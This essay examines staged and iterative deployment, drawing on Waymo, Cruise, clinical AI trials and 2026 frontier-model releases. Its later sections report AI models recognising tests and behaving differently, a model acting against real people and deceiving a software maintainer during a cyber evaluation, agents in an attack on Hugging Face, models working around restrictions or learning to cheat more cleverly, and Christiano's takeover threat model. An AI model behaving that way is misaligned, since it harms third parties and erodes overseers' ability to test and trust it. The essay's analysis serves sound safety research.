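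A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of failing this test, with at least one death in 275 million miles. If the death rate were only 20% lower than the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They suggested that pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use, and called for regulations that change as evidence comes in.

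By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

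The Waymo did not start either crash, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that a driver did nothing to cause. The fleet needs about 435 million miles to pass the same test if one death counts, and about 580 million if two do. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark for a service that drives mostly on city streets. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

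Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with the roughly 58 they would have been in at the human crash rate. The company adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive and, for injuries, for crashes that nobody reports to the police. It cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

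The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result with its own method. It used only crash reports from 2021 to 2024 that described crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

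This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. Crash counts need to be compared with miles driven. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025, but the company's crash rate per mile fell. US companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not the distance they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors, including Cruise.

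### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. That August, the Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

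On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, but here it injured her further.

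Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the staff did not disclose that the car had moved again after its first stop, and the agency learned this from another government body. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had connection problems, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

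The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November to change how the software responds after a collision. A year later, the company admitted submitting a false report to the federal regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

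Halving the fleet had exposed fewer people to Cruise's cars, but it could not reveal this fault in advance because the fault appeared only after a rare sequence of events. The recall shows that Cruise could have repaired the software within weeks, but regulators' trust took much longer to rebuild, and the company never returned to driverless public service.

### Waymo and school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off. The company was expanding quickly at the time, but it attributed the fault to a software change. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the fault.

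Waymo's software was designed to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the movements of others on the road, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. It sometimes misclassified a stopped Waymo as blocking a school bus and moved the car out of the way. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet in steps between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault.

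NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a news report about a Waymo that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

The citations came over about seven weeks, at a rate of roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had tried the new version on 1% of its fleet for two weeks, those cars would have covered about 40,000 miles and had only a 3% chance of receiving a citation. Waymo would almost certainly have missed the fault in a small stage that relied on complaints. Careful monitoring would have been more likely to find it, because many illegal passes probably went uncited.

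*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 23 illegal passes of school buses by late January 2026, and that some happened after the recall. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and was still asking in January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine illegal passes since May 2025. The August software release may not explain all of them, because the count began before it.

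One incident after the recall had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin, and its software sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that human drivers took five other vehicles past the same bus. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson (2026) report that Waymo's chief safety officer has argued that its cars handle school buses better than people do. That may be true, but a rate for human drivers would not show whether the correction had worked.

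NHTSA formally began examining that question in November 2026, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported updating every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

### Opening and closing the freeways

Waymo's freeway service is an example of a developer and a regulator moving a system both forwards and backwards through stages of deployment. The company began offering driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. During the pause, it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction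 zone incidents*.

The fault came back between 1 October and mid-November, when 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, though nobody was hurt. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce the chance of meeting a closure, but three of the 11 incidents happened three days later, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

On 11 November the DMV called driverless Waymos an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways. It noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to correct the problem. Another car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, resumed freeway testing with specialists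 at the wheel, and recalled about 4,500 vehicles.

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers could not have been used to foresee this, because it covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The cars' good record on surface streets had not shown that they were ready for freeways.

The DMV let Waymo continue on ordinary streets, whereas in 2023 it had stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars. According to Sierra Daily News, rules the agency adopted in April 2026 require companies to report the miles they drive and allow the agency to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. The mileage reports should make it possible to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors in California.

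Regulators can also investigate soon after a launch. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Medical software usually advises a person who makes the decision, so its effect depends partly on whether that person pays attention. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested one such tool, AI Consult, with OpenAI in 2025. It used a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit and gave a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible serious problem, such as a missing test or an unsuitable drug. The clinician had to look at a red warning before continuing, but still made the final decision.

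*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool therefore prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

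At first, clinicians often ignored the warnings. The researchers measured the share of visits that ended with a red signal unresolved. To get the same measure for the comparison group, they ran the software there without showing clinicians its warnings. In the opening weeks, the share was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Penda then appointed colleagues as champions for the tool, gave clinicians feedback on their use of it, and recognised those who used it well. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

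If Penda had judged the software on those first weeks, it might have withdrawn a useful tool. The early stage revealed a fault in how the clinics had introduced the software. But the measured benefit reflects the software and the campaign together, so another clinic that installs only the software should not expect the same result.

The study is weaker evidence about patients' health. When staff contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewing doctors scored clinicians' notes, so a tool that prompts fuller notes might improve the scores more than it improves care. OpenAI also helped run the study, which tested a product built on its own model.

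### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial measured a harder outcome and took longer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a process in which software first scored the images for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas.

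Halving the number of readers for most images could have caused radiologists to miss cancers, so the researchers planned an early safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023. Screening with the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, and both produced false alarms in 1.5% of women. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software.

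Those results made it unlikely that the new process was missing many more cancers, but they could not show that women were better off. Some of the extra cancers it found might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. Screening missed some of these, and others grew quickly between appointments. The researchers had to follow every woman for two years to count them.

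Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Women screened with the software had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 (82 cases), compared with 1.76 per 1,000 (93 cases) without it. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly met the standard the researchers had set beforehand, which was to accept the software if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and the two methods were equally good at clearing women who did not have cancer.

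Hospitals therefore have good evidence that they can use the software to reduce radiologists' workload without missing more cancers. Whether the software prevents deaths is still unknown. The trial took place in one region of Sweden, with one software product and mostly experienced radiologists, so a hospital elsewhere would need to check its own results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, one of the largest suppliers of electronic health records in the United States, moved much faster with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before independent researchers published a large test of it. Epic had tested it on hospital records, but hospitals could not see the details, and the Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed it.

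Wong and colleagues published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It produced alerts in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those stays did not involve sepsis. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%.

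Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals needed to adjust the model to their own patients. In 2022 it released a new version, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The original had used doctors' antibiotic orders as a signal, so some alerts came after a doctor suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time using those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

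A model that predicts poorly can still be useful in the right setting. At a hospital in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to care with or without alerts from Epic's model. The alerts also went to pharmacists. Patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. As at Penda, staff had a clear way to act on the warnings. If Epic had begun with a few randomised trials like this, hospitals could have learned where the model helped before hundreds of them installed it.

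### What made the errors visible

| Case | How the problem came to light | Comparison available | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Full video of the crash | None | State suspended permits after 22 days |
| Waymo and school buses | Company monitoring, a news report and bus cameras | Human drivers, but with uncertain rates | Recall, then further incidents |
| Waymo on freeways | Incidents in construction zones | None for freeways | State banned freeway use |
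| Penda Health | Count of unresolved warnings | Clinicians without the tool | New approach to training staff |
| Epic | Independent study of hospital records | Patients' actual diagnoses | Revised model the following year |

Mandatory reporting helps only with the events it covers. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes, which doesn't include a car driving past a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the news, and the most persistent evidence came from a school district's bus cameras. Cruise had to report its collision, but its first account left out the most important part. A developer's reports are more useful when someone else also has a record of the same event.

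One case is enough to reveal some faults. If a car drives into a lane where people are working, nobody needs a comparison group to see that it shouldn't have. A missed case of sepsis is harder to recognize as a fault, because some patients deteriorate whatever the hospital does, and doctors notice the alerts they receive more readily than those that never come. Hospitals already recorded who had developed sepsis, so the errors of Epic's sepsis model could be counted from the start, but for years nobody published the count.

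Finding an error also does little unless someone can act on it. Austin's school district had video evidence but could only ask Waymo to stop driving at certain hours. Hospitals could have switched off Epic's alerts but had little reason to until someone measured how many cases the alerts missed. The DMV had both evidence and authority in November 2026, and it barred Waymo from the freeways two days after the last three cars drove into a closure.

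## What small trials miss

California barred Waymo from its freeways because its cars had clearly driven where they should not. Many trials end without such an incident, which developers usually treat as a reason to widen the release. But even a large trial can miss harms that depend on how many people use the system, take longer than the trial to appear, or affect people who have not yet joined. Attackers and the models themselves may also behave differently during a trial, and after some releases the developer cannot act on later warnings.

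### Harms that grow faster than use

A developer who finds one harmful case with 1% of users might expect a hundred at full release. That is right only if each user's risk does not depend on how many others use the system. Suppose that people let AI agents negotiate for them, and that a fault appears only when two copies of the same agent deal with each other. If a share q of people use the agent and they meet at random, two copies meet in q² of all negotiations. With 10,000 harmful negotiations a day at full release, the stages look like this:

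| Share of people using the agent | Harmful negotiations per day | Forecast for full release if harm were proportional to use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Randomised trials can miss harms that also reach people without the system. Suppose job-seekers use AI to send so many applications that employers take longer to answer everybody. People with and without the tool wait equally long, so an A/B test finds no difference.

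After Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, some of the volunteers who maintain such software asked the company to report flaws more slowly. A single team using the model to look for flaws would hardly have troubled them. Similarly, a test of one agent could not have shown how hundreds of OpenAI's agents would act together in the July attack on Hugging Face.

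The best remedy is to give the system to nearly everyone in one town, school or company, and compare it with similar places that do not have it. This takes far more people, because people in the same place tend to be alike. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each place and ρ is the correlation between them. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11. To detect a rise in some problem from 1% to 2%, the developer would need about 25 towns in each group, or 25,000 people instead of 2,300.

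Some effects, such as those on a national election or a financial market, are too widespread to measure by comparing towns. In these cases, the developer can check whether harm per user rises from one stage to the next. In the example above, it rises tenfold between the 1% and 10% stages, which is a clear reason to stop.

### Harms slower than the trial

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, researchers had to follow every woman for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A frontier model's limited stage may last only two weeks. Suppose a harm appears six months after first use on average, with the same chance of appearing each day until it does. A 13-day stage, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, would reveal about 7% of the cases. Enrolling more people helps if a few cases appear early, but if the harm takes at least three months to develop, a stage that short would miss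 it however many people enrolled.

A developer can keep following the first users after widening the release. They have used the system longest, so a slow harm should appear among them first, but the warning is only as long as their head start. If everyone else joins 13 days later, a harm that takes six months to develop should appear among the first users only about 13 days before it appears among the rest. To get more warning, the developer has to wait longer between stages or find an early sign that reliably predicts the harm.

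Even sudden events can take a long time to discover. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside computer systems in several safety tests. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the people running the tests took at least several days to notice, and in some cases weeks or months. A developer who decides on the last day of a stage whether to move to the next one may therefore miss incidents that have happened but have not yet been found.

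### Early users who differ from later ones

Before releasing its image generator to the public, Stability AI tested it with more than 10,000 beta testers, who made 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each (Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*). Such enthusiastic users are good at finding technical faults, but they may have little in common with someone who tries the program once, or with a teenager who uses it to humiliate a classmate.

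The difference between early and eventual users matters most when a harm falls on a small group. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1% of users with a certain mental illness and nobody else. If 2% of the eventual users have the illness, the chatbot harms one user in 5,000. If only 0.1% of the early users have it, the chatbot harms one early user in 100,000. A trial of 10,000 people would include ten with the illness and would probably harm none of them, while a release to a million people would harm 200.

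Choosing trial users at random from everyone who will eventually get the system removes most of this bias. The developer should also deliberately recruit people from small groups at high risk, with medical supervision where needed. A trial that included 300 people with the illness would have a 95% chance of revealing the harm.

Wider access can expose flaws quickly. Solaiman recounts that Meta released its language model Galactica with a public demo in 2022 and withdrew the demo within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation.

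### Attackers who wait

A criminal who finds a way to misuse a system has little reason to try it during a small trial, when the developer is watching closely and could block the method before most people have access. The criminal loses almost nothing by waiting a few weeks. Low misuse in an early stage is therefore poor evidence about misuse later. Choosing users at random does not help, because the few attackers in the sample can hold back too.

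The release of Fable 5 shows how much can change once a system is public. Testers had attacked its safeguards at length beforehand. Yet within three days of the release, the US government restricted the system because of a narrow jailbreak, which researchers at Amazon had reported but a criminal would have kept secret.

Real attackers may not take part in a small trial, so developers have to hire testers to stand in for them and give those testers advantages, as OpenAI did when it let outside testers see its monitoring system's reasoning. Developers should also treat the first weeks of general availability as another stage, with close monitoring and a quick way to restrict individual functions.

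### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a drug, a language model may be able to detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when a situation looks like a test, good trial results reveal little about its behaviour in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs.

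That figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, which it could do without acting any differently. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary work, the suspicion would not help it tell the two apart. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's automated audits, which score whether a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, including whether it became safer or more dangerous.

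A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. In July 2026, the UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and gave it access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Suspecting a test may therefore have made it behave worse.

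The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This makes its stated belief that it was in a simulation a doubtful excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. To avoid the opposite error of trusting good behaviour too readily, developers can use tests that closely resemble real work, such as replayed conversations. A small release has an advantage over these tests because it involves real users and real work.

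### Releases that nobody can recall

Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages. In August 2022 it was running the model for beta testers and giving the weights to researchers who applied, with a public release to follow. The weights leaked before that release, reportedly on the forum 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities (AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*). The company had intended to publish the weights soon anyway, so it mainly lost the choice of when to do so and the time to act on what the testers had found.

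A trial that gives researchers copies of a model's weights fails to limit access if any one of them leaks the weights. If 1,000 researchers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023 only to researchers it approved case by case, and the weights leaked a week later. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, so people can share them easily and without a trace.

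Websites that host models can delete their copies, which puts off many casual users. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, determined people can still find copies elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction.

The best protection is to finish a hosted stage before giving the weights to anyone outside the company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) shows how widely the delay before releasing weights varies. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest weights 264 days after announcing the model. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening hosted access in July 2026, and the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out the day those models were announced. A model's size can still limit who benefits from its release or misuses it, since few organisations have the hardware to run Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

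A hosted stage tests the model with its safeguards in place, but people who download the weights can retrain the model to remove them. The developer should therefore do the same retraining and test the result before releasing the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that after release, the websites that distribute the model and the companies that build products on it have most of the remaining control.

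### How experts rated staged deployment

Many of these weaknesses came up in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of specialists on 27 ways to reduce the risks of the largest models. The survey was sent to 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 completed it. The experts rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. One measure was to start with few users and applications, expand access as monitoring increased confidence, and offer the model as a hosted service before any release of its weights.

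Staged deployment was not among the eight priority measures. More than 40% of the experts had included each of those eight among the ten they chose, and more than half thought each would be effective against every kind of risk. Safety incident reporting was the strongest, with 70% to 91% considering it effective, depending on the risk. Feasibility does not explain why staged deployment was left out, because at least 91% thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible.

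In their comments, several experts valued staged deployment because it reveals unforeseen risks early and allows time to respond. Others objected that it may miss risks that emerge only at larger scale or among more diverse users, that attackers could wait for the wider release, and that it does not apply to open-source models. Individual experts worried about unequal access, how to define the stages, and false assurance if a trial missed a major risk. Some of the extra measures the experts proposed would help with these problems, including A/B tests of models already in use, automatic rollback after serious incidents, and a ban on releasing weights before an evaluation.

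The survey measures informed opinion, not results. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and just 8% of respondents worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. In practice, companies have mostly chosen their own deployment stages, so the ratings may be too generous.

### Learning from one system to prepare for the next

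Some of what a small trial misses will appear once a system is in general use. By then its developer is usually preparing a successor, and under iterative deployment, the developer uses what it learns to make that successor safer. OpenAI explained the reasoning in a March 2025 statement that contrasts two views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. In the first view, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, and developers can only practise for it by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need. In the second, AGI is one point in a series of steadily improving systems, and developers learn something from each release about the next. OpenAI had come to hold the second view and concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

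Deploying the language model GPT-3 taught OpenAI more about how people would misuse it. When it opened access through a waiting list in 2020, the company had prepared mainly for misuse that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Neither had featured prominently in its risk assessments. OpenAI could see this misuse because GPT-3, unlike GPT-2, ran on the company's servers.

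Lessons from deploying one system help with the next only if the two are similar enough. By the rule of three, if 300,000 uses of one model cause no harm, its rate of harm is probably no higher than 1 in 100,000. If a new model's rate could be at most twice as high, its upper bound is 1 in 50,000. If it could be ten times as high, the bound is 1 in 10,000, or 10,000 harmful uses a day for a system with 100 million daily uses. If there is no limit on how much the rate can change, the old model's record provides no bound.

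For ordinary misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the assumption has held up fairly well. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each type of misbehaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model worked as well on average as Williams and colleagues' replay method. But OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of Oxford University said that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little.

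### When the next system is different

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), supported iterative deployment for the models of the time but rejected the assumption that progress would be steady. He expects some new models to differ enough from earlier ones that existing safeguards stop working, probably just when greater capability makes such a failure more dangerous. He considers iterative deployment worthwhile only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

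Events in 2026 support his point about jumps in capability. OpenAI's long-running model worked around restrictions in ways that tests designed for earlier models had not revealed. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find far more flaws in Firefox than an earlier Claude model had. In both cases, however, the developer noticed the change while few people had access, and restricted the model further or kept it restricted. OpenAI had already suggested in a 2025 statement that it might limit riskier systems to trusted users or release only the tools those systems had built. Staged deployment can therefore still help when iterative deployment fails because a model is too new.

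Anthropic had to accept many false alarms to release a similarly powerful model to the public as Fable 5. Mowshowitz estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards interrupt about 5% of ordinary requests.

A series of small steps can cross a risk threshold without any single step looking alarming. In one of Anthropic's tests for biological risks, graders estimated how long expert teams would have needed to reproduce their work without the model. They estimated 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2, yet Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Three more increases of the same proportion would bring the figure to about 85 days. Comparing each model only with the previous one might miss this growth,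 which a threshold fixed in advance would catch.

Development may also be speeding up. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If so, releases the same length of time apart could differ by nearly twice as much.

### Failures too large to learn from

People can learn from experience only if they can recover from it. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, fears that recovery will soon stop being possible. In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempt by AI systems to take power would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents were not trying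 to take over and did not treat humans as obstacles. He thinks a takeover attempt could come as early as 2027, and that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly even.

Christiano also doubts that developers are learning the right lessons. When they penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. A developer who then sees less cheating cannot tell whether the correction worked or only made the cheating harder to detect, so each round could make developers more confident without making the model safer.

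The known incidents of 2026 were all recoverable, and some led to improvements, as is supposed to happen in iterative deployment. After Mythos 5 acted against real people during testing, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. It restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, then resumed most of its work about two months after reporting the incident (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

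But a record of recoverable failures is weak evidence that the next failure will be recoverable. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 20 releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to 14% per release. Even a 1% risk per release would mean an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 releases. Ordinary trial and error cannot reduce such a risk to an acceptable level, so the case for releasing a system that might fail catastrophically has to rest on evidence from before the release.

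### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In its statement, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to the older view that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release, replied that none of the caution depended on this view. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that this was entirely consistent with iterative deployment.

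The record mostly supports him. OpenAI used outside research on each version before releasing the next, although its first announcement contained no plan for a series of releases. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that the worries look silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI released the model gradually to test whether they were justified while it could still turn the model off. OpenAI could have turned off the largest version, but not the smaller ones that people had downloaded.

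Brundage was more concerned about the future. He thought the statement set a burden of proof under which a company would delay a release only if there were overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". The economics of irreversible decisions supports his objection. In the simplest example of the value of waiting, a one-in-five chance of harm, which is far from overwhelming evidence, was enough to make delay the better choice, provided that waiting would reveal whether the release was harmful and that nobody could undo it. However, OpenAI's statement does not openly demand overwhelming evidence, and even recommends acting before risks fully materialise.

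Companies' behavior since then has been mixed. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after the model had found thousands of real vulnerabilities, which would satisfy a demanding standard of proof. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Mythos* (2026) that OpenAI, by contrast, had only a general worry about GPT-2, because it did not know what effect the model would have. The release of GPT-5.6 Sol fits Brundage's warning better, because OpenAI went ahead even though its own monitoring had shown more unwanted actions than with the previous model. The US government went to the other extreme with Fable 5 and forced its withdrawal over a single narrow jailbreak.

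Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, would put the burden on the developer. He told Nolan that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach reckless experimentation. His objection is strongest when the people exposed never chose to take part, as with the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive during AISI's test.

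### Time for society to adapt

OpenAI also argues that small steps give people time to adjust. A school that has already changed its homework for one chatbot can deal with a slightly better one more easily than it could have dealt with both at once. The same goes for a bank whose customers start getting calls from convincing fake voices, or a court that has to judge whether a photograph is genuine. Using a system also teaches people what it does badly, which a warning alone is unlikely to do.

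The argument depends on the time between steps as well as their size. Between June and mid-November 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A school that revises its exams once a year would not have adjusted to any of them in that time. Even experts adapt at different speeds. When Anthropic's models found security flaws in software, companies with their own security teams fixed them much faster than open-source volunteers did. Smaller steps would not have helped the volunteers much if they had also come more often, because the volunteers needed more people or more time between steps.

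### Releases that speed up competitors

Releasing a system can change how fast the whole field moves, which no trial of the system itself would measure. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, mainly acted as a "starting gun" for a huge increase in AI spending. Competitors can also train their models on a released model's outputs, and a company that releases every model as soon as it is ready encourages others to do the same. Releasing in small steps could therefore bring later steps sooner and leave less time to learn from each.

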